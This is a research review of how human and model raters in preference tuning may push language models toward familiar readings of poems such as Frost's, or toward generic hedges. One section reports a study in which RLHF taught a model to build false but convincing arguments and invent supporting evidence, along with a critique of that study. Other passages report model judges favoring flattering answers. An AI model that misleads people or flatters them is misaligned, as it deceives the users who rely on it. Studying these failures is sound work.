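The table shows how often each group preferred the AI excerpt. The shares for prompted AI are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, and the others are the paper's own estimates. When the AI excerpt came from ordinary prompting, the trained readers usually chose the human excerpt, but the general readers leaned toward the AI one on quality. A reward model that learned from the general readers would therefore have favored writing that the trained readers usually rejected.

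General readers also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for the quality of prompted writing, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. Any one general reader's choice was close to unpredictable, but even a slight shared preference can show up across the thousands of choices a reward model learns from.

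Trained readers also penalized clichés in the prompted excerpts. Clichés accounted for about 16 percent of their tendency to reject text that detection software identified as AI-written, a tendency that general readers lacked. The popular reading of Frost is something of a cliché, so raters who don't mind clichés in a story may not mind them in an explanation. This is only an analogy, because an MFA teaches people to write fiction and poetry, not to judge criticism. The last two columns also suggest caution about experts. The MFA readers chose the AI excerpts too once special training had removed the AI's stylistic quirks, so an expert rater might prefer a graceful account of the popular reading to a clumsy one of the scholarly reading.

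### Confident wording and unsettled opinions

The way an answer sounds can change how accurate it seems. Hosking and colleagues had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or in other versions to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

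The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

Overall ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise ratings, or good answers may simply sound more assured. In a separate test, they estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual mistakes lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in answers written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, so a bad first impression had apparently affected the crowdworkers' judgment of the facts.

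This could be bad for scholarly readings. The popular reading sounds confident ("Frost is telling us to have the courage to follow our own path"), while a careful critic writes that Frost "seems" to be smiling and that the appeal of the lonely road may still be real. If raters treat interpretations as they treated product descriptions, these qualifications will make the better answer look less reliable. But a scholar can state confidently that the two roads were equally worn, and qualify only the claims about what Frost meant by it. The models in this experiment date from 2023, and raters may since have become more suspicious of fluent answers.

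Some raters may have no view of the poem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They looked for signs of this in PRISM, a set of human ratings of chatbot replies. In 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

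One rater gave a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. The generic hedge that a poem "has many possible meanings" could seem balanced or evasive too. Raters may also understand "helpful" differently. Someone who wants help with an essay would judge the two readings of Frost by different standards from someone who wants a line for a graduation card, though each could be consistent.

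Such inconsistencies average out over many raters only if people without a settled opinion err equally in every direction. They did not in PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful various requests are. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether removing them would also produce a better reward model.

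Rating harm is very different from interpreting poetry, but the same reasoning applies. Raters with no opinion about Frost have probably still seen the poem's last three lines on a poster, so the opinions they form on the spot may lean toward the popular reading. Typicality bias, their tendency to prefer familiar text, would also favor that reading.

### Do raters teach models to sound right?

Wen and colleagues make the stronger claim that RLHF can teach a model to convince people of wrong answers, even when the developer doesn't intend it. One of their two tasks, answering questions about long passages, is the closest of these experiments to literary interpretation. A model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. A rater with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

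The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most adults about 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, the raters were wrong about 41 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the time limit was already a serious problem.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model, a version of Llama 2 7B, against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena preferences. Raters accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often than before, although slightly fewer were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The trained model had learned to build consistent but false arguments and to select or invent supporting evidence from the passage, much as a critic might defend a bad reading with a misleading quotation.

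Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that bugs could explain much of the effect. During training, the code cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could rarely work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not check whether an answer was right. Training could therefore reward little except persuasive argument.

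When Fluri and colleagues gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they tried the new setup with the shortened stories and with the story hidden from the reward model again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the other changes must also have contributed to the difference from the original result.

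Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the judges' information on purpose, because human judges often work without the full text. Fluri and colleagues point out that the published paper doesn't mention this, and that the judges in the earlier study cited to defend the design had other ways of checking an argument. Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, and they tested only one of the three training setups. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

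The criticism greatly weakens the case that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The human results still show that people accept many wrong answers when they have three minutes and a long text. The bug, which hid the story from the reward model, may be the most instructive part for canonical texts. Raters may also judge an answer about *The Turn of the Screw* without the novella in front of them, and many will remember it only vaguely, which gives the most plausible-sounding account an advantage. The repaired experiment suggests making sure that whoever judges the answer can see the text.

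### When a model does the rating

A model judge can read a whole novella in seconds, which removes the time limit. But post-training tends to make a model's writing more predictable, and it could also bias the model toward predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Versions from each stage of training, starting with the base model, wrote very short stories. The researchers measured how predictable each story was by giving it to the other family's base model and recording the probability that model assigned to each token. Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. So that the base models could judge too, the researchers compared the probabilities each judge gave to "A" and "B" as the next token after the two stories. They repeated every comparison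 with the stories in the opposite order.

As expected, post-training made the models' stories less surprising than those from their base models, by 7 to 9 percent for the OLMo-2 versions and 24 to 25 percent for Zephyr. But when asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point in the main estimates, though the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

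Training did make the judges worse in other ways. When asked which story was more creative, they became more influenced by length and by the order of the stories, and they no longer applied the word correctly. Both base models usually preferred a story to a scrambled copy of its words, but no trained judge did so reliably, and one Zephyr version chose the scrambled copy 87 percent of the time. The judges passed this test when asked which text was "better". The wording of a question about interpretations might matter just as much, since a judge asked for the more "original" reading of Frost could reward Robert Graves's theory about the British army.

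Preferring the predictable is sometimes reasonable. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make less predictable stories of equal quality, but several came out incoherent. When they compared the stories without knowing which was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. Readings of texts pose the same difficulty, because fringe theories and new scholarship are both unfamiliar, and a judge has to check the evidence to tell them apart.

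Model judges aren't yet good at scoring interpretations of poems. Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Poller*, had GPT-4 interpret 40 unpublished Chinese poems and asked the five poets who wrote them to score the interpretations. The poets gave an average of 79 out of 100. Four model judges gave averages between 88 and 93, with the highest from GPT-4, which was grading its own work. When Wang and colleagues told the judges to play the part of the poet, GPT-4 and DeepSeek moved closer to the poets' scores, but Qwen and Claude moved further away. The judges were too generous to interpretations in general, but the study doesn't show whether they would favor familiar ones, because unpublished poems have no popular reading.

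Judges in LALA had the specialists' ideal answers to compare against. With that help, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the specialists on which model scored higher in 132 of 136 pairs of tested models, although Sol and the specialists graded separate sets of answers. Qwen3 14B, a much smaller judge, did worse. In one question, a man in a bright shirt gives a woman a gardener's phone number. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop, as if she meant the shirt. One model's explanation of the joke relied on a vinyl record that appears nowhere in the question. Qwen gave the explanation full marks and wrote that it fully covered the ideal answer, while Sol gave it zero. Foster and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not have understood the joke well enough to grade explanations of it.

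Most preference data come without an ideal answer, so a model judge has to rely on its own understanding of the text. On LALA's literary questions, models often understood the text poorly. A model that explains Othello's tender speech as jealousy will probably accept the same explanation from another model. Human raters make this mistake too, but a group of them will usually include someone who knows the play, whereas a single model judge may repeat the same misreading every time. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the judge the text and an expert's rubric.

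Model judges can also reward faults that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one fault at a time, then compared the choices of reward models and model judges with those of human majorities. On pairs that tested vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. These pairs came from questions about language-processing research, not poems, but a generic hedge is vague in a similar way. The model judges also chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If a student asks, "Isn't this poem about having the courage to be different?", the flattering answer is to agree.

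## How preference optimization magnifies a small preference for the familiar

Preference tuning can turn raters' slight preference for the more familiar of two answers into a much stronger preference in the model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this typicality bias in raters and worked out how training on their ratings should affect a model. Their theory covers any question with several acceptable answers, but neither they nor the later studies of narrowing tested readings of canonical texts.

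### Measuring the bias

Familiar answers may also be better answers, so Zhang and colleagues had to separate familiarity from quality. They used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had scored for correctness and overall helpfulness. It contained 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores. They checked whether the more familiar answer in a pair tended to score higher for helpfulness.

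The researchers used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure how familiar an answer's wording was. A base model gives a high probability to wording that resembles what people usually write, so they averaged the log probability of the answer's tokens.

They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool in preference tuning, to connect familiarity with raters' choices. Under this model, each answer has a reward, and raters choose an answer whose reward is higher by *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal rewards mean a 50 percent chance, and an advantage of 0.2 means about 55 percent. The weight α (alpha) is how much the reward rises when the average log probability rises by one, so it would be zero if raters ignored familiarity.

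The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer's probability of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as it went from clearly less predictable than its rival to clearly more predictable (from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above). When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

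If two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may still be clearer or better organized, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. The estimates of α therefore probably include some reasonable preferences as well as bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini had the same problem when they tried to write less predictable stories of equal quality.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check on four sets of preference data. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, where chance would be 50 percent. The tendency was weakest for summaries that people had compared, and it also appeared in a set judged by GPT-4. The check didn't match answers for correctness, so some of the agreement may only mean that better answers are also more probable.

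### Why a small bias can have a large effect

The mathematics concerns one question and all the answers a model could give to it. Let *p*(*y*) be the base model's probability for answer *y*, and let *q*(*y*) be the answer's true quality. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*).

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term is a deduction, and it is larger for unusual answers. (Their full formula also has a noise term, but this is the same for every answer to a question and makes no difference to the result.)

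Preference tuning looks for new probabilities, *t*(*y*), that make the average reward high without moving too far from the base model. It does this by maximizing

the sum over all answers of *t*(*y*) × [*r*(*y*) − β log(*t*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))].

The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. If β were zero, the best strategy would be to always give the answer with the highest reward.

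At the best set of probabilities, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This is only possible if *r*(*y*) − β log(*t*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) has the same value for every answer. Rearranging that condition gives

*t*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need dividing by their total to add up to one. The last step is to put in the formula for the reward. The term α log *p*(*y*), divided by β and placed in the exponential, becomes *p*(*y*) raised to the power α/β. The result is

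*t*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*q*(*y*)/β).

Without typicality bias, α is zero and the exponent is 1. Answers of equal quality then keep the proportions they had in the base model. Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which widens every gap between a common answer and a rare one.

Suppose a base model gives the popular reading of "The Road Not Taken" with probability 0.6, the scholarly reading with probability 0.3 and a generic hedge with probability 0.1, and that all three answers have equal quality. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing each by their sum, 0.244, gives about 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. The popular reading was twice as likely as the scholarly one before tuning and is now eight times as likely. The table shows how the result depends on α and β. All the numbers are invented.

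| α | β | Exponent | Popular reading | Scholarly reading | Generic hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.703 | 0.249 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.0001 |

The two readings are equally likely after tuning only if the scholarly reading's quality exceeds the popular reading's by (α + β) × ln 2, which is about 0.21 when α is 0.2 and β is 0.1. About 0.07 of this offsets the popular reading's higher probability in the base model, and the other 0.14 offsets the raters' bias.

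That requirement is modest, since by the Bradley–Terry formula, raters with no typicality bias would choose an answer with an advantage of 0.21 about 55 percent of the time. If the advantage were 0.5, they would choose it about 62 percent of the time, and the tuned model would give the scholarly reading with probability 0.95, even with the same typicality bias as before. Tuning magnifies a small preference for good answers just as it magnifies one for familiar answers. Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe typicality bias as a tiebreaker, which matters most when many answers are about equally good. For Frost, the result therefore depends on whether raters recognize the scholarly reading as better.

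### What the formula leaves out

The worked example shows the direction of the effect but not its actual size. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't simply replace the 0.2 in the example, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, their α of 0.57 becomes about 0.003 in the formula, and with β at 0.1 the exponent would be about 1.03 rather than 3. The effect could still matter, because whole answers differ enormously in probability. If one of these answers has a log probability that is higher by 0.1 per token on average, the bias multiplies its odds against the other by about 1.8.

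The formula also applies to whole answers. A model can express one reading in thousands of ways, and the formula sharpens the probability of each wording separately. Suppose the popular reading's 0.6 is split evenly among six wordings, while the scholarly reading's 0.3 and the hedge's 0.1 each belong to a single wording. With an exponent of 3, the six popular wordings contribute 0.001 each, or 0.006 together, and the scholarly one contributes 0.027. After normalization, the scholarly reading has a probability of 0.79 and the popular reading only 0.18, although the popular reading was twice as likely in the base model. Sharpening favors answers with stock phrasing, which is one reason a generic hedge could also win.

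Developers usually penalize movement away from the instruction-tuned model, not the base model. If familiarity still depends on the base model, the formula becomes

*t*(*y*) ∝ *s*(*y*) × *p*(*y*)^(α/β) × exp(*q*(*y*)/β),

where *s*(*y*) is the instruction-tuned model's probability. In the Frost example, the bias then favors the popular reading by four to one. If instruction tuning had already made the scholarly reading four times as likely as the popular one, the two would end up level. A good first stage of training can therefore protect a scholarly reading from the next one.

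Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. More data gives a better estimate of what raters prefer, including any preference for familiar text.

### Which stage narrows the answers

The theory predicts that preference tuning causes response homogenization, in which a model's repeated answers to one question narrow until they all have the same meaning. Researchers can look for this by asking the same question many times at each stage of training.

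In the preprint *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the independent researcher Mingyi Liu did this with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The table gives the percentage of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group, and the average number of groups per question. Each row covers the same 200 questions.

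| Models | Measure | Base model | After instruction tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | One group (%) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Zephyr | Average groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu-3 | One group (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Tulu-3 | Average groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | One group (%) | 1.0 | not available | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Average groups | 9.26 | not available | 3.58 |

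Liu concludes that DPO, the preference-tuning method used for Zephyr, causes the collapse and instruction tuning does not. The percentages for Zephyr fit that conclusion, but they represent only three questions after instruction tuning and eight after DPO. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, which suggests both stages narrowed the answers.

Tulu-3 fits the theory less well. Its answers narrowed slightly during instruction tuning, then became almost as varied as the base model's after DPO and reinforcement learning. Zephyr and Tulu-3 both used a β of 0.1 for DPO, so β can't explain the difference between them. Tulu-3's preference data came from several domains, and its developers had corrected for raters' preference for long answers, while Zephyr's data came from a single dataset. Typicality bias may have been weaker in Tulu-3's data, but Liu didn't measure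 it. Qwen3-14B's answers narrowed far more than either model's, but outsiders can't tell at which stage this happened because its developers haven't released the intermediate version.

The percentages also depend heavily on how Liu measured them. When Liu let Qwen3-14B write up to 200 tokens instead of 40, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 32 to 8 percent in a test on 50 questions. On all 790 questions, that share was 40 percent with the character method but 79 percent with a method that compares meanings. For 322 questions, the ten answers differed in wording but meant the same thing by the second measure. Under a stricter method, which required each answer to imply the other, only 6 to 9 percent of the 200 questions had a single group. An explanation of Frost usually runs well past 40 tokens, so these figures are better for comparing models than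 for predicting how often an assistant would repeat one reading.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared more stages and more kinds of task. It studied 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released every intermediate version. Two lines of the model went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but with different data. The Think line learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. The Instruct line started from the instruction-tuned Think model and then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

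The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. Think lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity during instruction tuning and another 4 percentage points during DPO, then regained 4 points during reinforcement learning. Instruct had lost 38 percent by the end of instruction tuning, then lost another 23 points during DPO and 5 during reinforcement learning. The two finished with similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38 percent for Think and 34 percent for Instruct.

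Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of the training examples. In their account, two teachers with similar habits left Think with so little variety that DPO could remove almost none, while Instruct still had some. This explanation isn't certain, because the researchers didn't vary the number of teachers separately and the two lines differed in other ways. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that instruction tuning can also leave a model's answers too varied, depending on the model and the data.

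These results limit how much typicality bias can explain. Nobody compares two answers during instruction tuning, so raters' preferences can't directly cause the narrowing at that stage. Those preferences may contribute indirectly, because the models that wrote Olmo 3's examples had themselves been post-trained and could have passed on a narrowed range of answers. A developer who wanted an assistant to give several readings of *The Turn of the Screw* would therefore need varied example answers as well as better raters.

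### A narrower range of answers can be a better one

None of these measurements shows which answer remains after tuning. If a base model gives the popular reading of Frost six times in ten and a tuned model gives it every time, the range of answers has narrowed. It has narrowed even more if the tuned model corrects the popular reading every time.

In one of Liu's examples, the answer that survived tuning is right. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the tuned model gave the same answer all ten times, that they pass harmlessly through the body. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it sometimes gave the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", and sometimes the historical wording, "The Regulars are coming out". The Revere question is the closest in the experiment to a contest between popular and scholarly readings, and tuning removed neither answer,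 so a student who asked only once could still have received the wrong one.

Across TruthfulQA as a whole, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most common of a model's 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking the single answer the model produces when it always picks the most probable token. They attribute this to the models converging on the misconception that a question tests. But it happened with all the models, so tuning is unlikely to be the only reason. The misconceptions were probably already common in the base model's answers, as the popular reading of a famous poem might be.

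On tasks where a program could check the answers, the researchers measured how much of the lost diversity came from losing wrong answers and how much came from correct answers becoming more alike. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 percent came from correct answers becoming more alike, so most of the change was an improvement. On a test of following detailed instructions, 83 percent did. No program can separate the two for literature. The researchers also acknowledge that their measures show when answers become more alike but not which perspectives disappear.

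For question C, about the ghosts, the best outcome might look like complete homogenization, because an assistant that always presented the apparitionist and non-apparitionist cases, with evidence for each, would give the same answer every time. A base model that described the ghosts as real in half its answers and imaginary in the other half would score higher for diversity, but each student would get only one side. A researcher judging a tuned model's readings therefore has to read the answers as well as count how many kinds there are.

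### Five chatbots and one new poem

An informal test from June 2026 suggests that narrowing can extend across companies. In *Experiment*, a poet who publishes online as xpcallahan (2026) describes giving a new poem, "The History", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity. The poem involves a patient named Carol, a doctor, and a woman named Donna. The poet predicted that the chatbots would describe a marginalized woman abused by a callous doctor and a cruel health system, and defended by an ally.

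All five did, in language the poet describes as nearly identical. The instructions said that italics marked spoken dialogue, but all five read Donna's italicized speech as her private thoughts. Several called the poem free verse, although it follows a fixed syllable count based on the Japanese tanka. When a second prompt asked them to consider whether Donna had a part in what happened to Carol, they gave variations on the same account with more praise for Donna.

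The poet then gave the chatbots seven reading-comprehension questions. All five correctly answered questions 2 to 6, most of which required only quotations, but none used those answers to reconsider its interpretation in question 7. This resembles the tuned models' trouble with Othello's tender speech in LALA. "The History" was new, so the chatbots had no popular reading to repeat and seem to have supplied a familiar kind of story. The poet thinks a run of words marking someone as poor, unemployed and lesbian prompted that story, and calls "The Road Not Taken" the classic example of this kind of misreading.

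The test can't show that post-training was responsible. It didn't include a base model, which might have produced the same story from the same words. It used only one poem, which wasn't canonical. The poet also made the prediction and judged the answers, and another reader might find more support in the text for the chatbots' account. The five products may not represent five independent models, since Copilot and Perplexity have both used models from other companies. A stronger test would give base and tuned models several unfamiliar poems and ask critics who didn't know the prediction to judge the readings.

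### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no further training. A user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. If a tuned model always gives the most typical response to a request, it will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but a request for several with a typical set of jokes, which contains some variety. Asking for probabilities should also make the model more likely to reproduce how common each answer was in its original training text.

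They tested the method on about ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The table gives averages for the basic version of the method. The first three rows show how different the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The last row gives the share of valid answers that the models found for questions such as "Name a US state."

| Task | One answer per request (%) | List of answers (%) | List with probabilities (%) |
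|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Writing stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Writing jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Questions with many valid answers | 10 | 64 | 67 |

When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, it said California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it named 20 states and said California five times. Accuracy on a separate set of factual questions hardly changed. The model could evidently still produce the other states after tuning, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that tuning leaves stored knowledge largely in place.

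Most of the improvement came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added much less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of request in search of ways to collect as many good, distinct answers as possible. Asking for all the valid answers at once produced a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time. Users can do this now, without waiting for developers to try to remove the bias during training.

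A user could ask for the main interpretations of "The Road Not Taken" and the lines that support each one. This gives the scholarly reading a place in the answer even if the model would normally lead with the popular one. Asking for a probability for each interpretation would add little and might mislead. If the probabilities work as Zhang and colleagues intend, they reflect how often an interpretation appears in ordinary writing, so the popular reading of Frost could correctly get the highest one. The number of interpretations requested also matters, because a model asked for five interpretations of Ezekiel's vision may include the spaceship only to fill the list.

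## Why tuned models answer "interpretations vary"

When raters disagree about a poem, preference tuning can favor an answer that few of them like best. If some raters want the popular reading of "The Road Not Taken" and others want the scholarly one, both groups may accept a remark that the poem has many meanings. This explanation of the generic hedge is theoretical. The closest experiments concern trivia, contested claims and religion, and several have results that count against it.

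### How a second choice can win

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when its data omit something that influenced the ratings, which the paper calls hidden context. The rater's identity is one example, because developers usually pool everyone's choices anonymously. The reward model then has to give each answer a single score, even if the raters wanted different things.

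They proved that such a model ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives, which is equivalent to the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters rank three answers to question A about Frost's poem from best to worst. Forty-five percent rank them popular reading, hedge, scholarly reading. Thirty-five percent rank them scholarly, hedge, popular, and the remaining 20 percent rank them hedge, popular, scholarly.

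| Answer | Raters who like it best (%) | Win rates against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic hedge | 20 | 0.55 against popular, 0.65 against scholarly | 0.60 |
| Popular reading | 45 | 0.45 against hedge, 0.65 against scholarly | 0.55 |
| Scholarly reading | 35 | 0.35 against each | 0.35 |

The hedge comes first because nobody ranks it last. Each of the two larger groups prefers it to the reading they reject.

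The theorem holds because training adjusts the scores until the average win rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for each answer matches its actual average. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its actual average must also be higher. In this example, the hedge scores about 0.14 above the popular reading and 0.69 above the scholarly reading.

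Preference tuning then magnifies these gaps. The base model from the earlier example gives the popular reading with probability 0.6, the scholarly reading with 0.3 and the hedge with 0.1. After tuning with β at 0.1, the model gives the popular reading about 60 percent of the time and the hedge about 40 percent. With β at 0.05, the hedge rises to 72 percent. In both cases the scholarly reading almost disappears, although more than a third of the raters liked it best.

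In the table, the hedge also beats each rival in a direct vote, so a simple majority would choose it too. But the hedge can have the highest average win rate even when most raters prefer another answer. Suppose 51 percent of raters rank the answers, from best to worst, as popular, hedge, scholarly, while 29 percent rank them scholarly, hedge, popular and 20 percent rank them hedge, scholarly, popular. The popular reading is the majority's favorite, but its average win rate is 0.51 and the hedge's is 0.60. The hedge leads because it beats the scholarly reading more often than the popular reading does.

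That lead depends on which answers the raters see. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers. If developers draw pairs from a model that gives the scholarly reading less than about 5 percent of the time, the popular reading comes first in this second example. A real reward model also scores answers to many questions, so its score for a hedge about Frost may come mostly from ratings of hedges about other things.

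Average win rates also don't measure how strongly raters feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention those grants less, even though a few users badly need the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone.

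One of the paper's remedies could encourage hedging. The researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, then judged the answer by the low end of that range. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, this lowered the rate at which one such model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 32 to 13 percent, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. But because this method avoids answers that some raters dislike, it could also favor a hedge that nobody ranks last.

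This argument holds only if raters accept the hedge as a second choice. If the 45 percent in the first example preferred even the scholarly reading to a hedge, the hedge's average win rate would fall to 0.375, and the scholarly reading would come first with 0.575. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much real raters dislike an answer that doesn't commit to a reading.

### The penalty for sounding unsure

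People who rate answers seem to dislike expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets used to train an open reward model. Phrases expressing uncertainty appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with such phrases 9 percent less often than plain ones, but they didn't favor expressions of certainty over plain texts.

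The difference is small, and some of it may arise because writers who sound unsure may also be wrong more often. The pattern was much clearer in the reward model trained on these data. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, using openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86.

In a comparison of three versions of GPT-3, the base and instruction-tuned versions used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the RLHF version did the opposite. This fits the idea that preference tuning discourages doubt, though all the models date from 2023 or earlier.

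In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) later found similar penalties with tighter controls. They attached random confidence scores to answers and used reward models to compare copies that differed only in that score. The models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with high confidence, whether or not the answer was good. On a test of everyday reasoning, preference-tuned models also reported high confidence more often than their instruction-tuned versions did.

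*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested doubt expressed in words instead of numbers. Its reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When the right answer expressed doubt, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found the same problem in language models used as judges. All the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers with phrases about confidence, especially phrases that expressed uncertainty.

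These experiments used questions with right answers. People have good reason to dislike an uncertain answer about the capital of Mauritania, but they may expect some doubt about the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw*. Still, the results make it unlikely that preference tuning would teach a model to say "I'm not sure what this poem means."

### "I'm not sure" and "scholars disagree"

A model can avoid committing to an interpretation without sounding unsure by saying "Scholars disagree about what the poem means." This is a claim about scholars, which the model can make with complete confidence, while "I'm not sure what the poem means" expresses the speaker's own doubt. A reward model that penalizes "I'm not sure" might treat the claim about scholars as a plain statement, the kind that scored best in Zhou and colleagues' test.

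The second sentence is also hard to prove wrong, because readers have disagreed about nearly every famous poem. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this is a reason reward models favor vague answers. If raters rarely catch errors in vague statements, the training data will contain few examples of raters rejecting such statements.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) guards against a similar problem in image captioning. It trains a model with a judge that compares the claims in its captions. Captions full of uncertain phrases can score too well under such a judge, so the paper sets an allowance for these phrases based on caption length and reduces the reward for any beyond it. Five extra phrases cut the reward to about 61 percent of its original value. A judge that checks individual claims may therefore need an extra penalty to discourage hedging, whereas a reward model that scores whole answers may penalize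 hedging itself.

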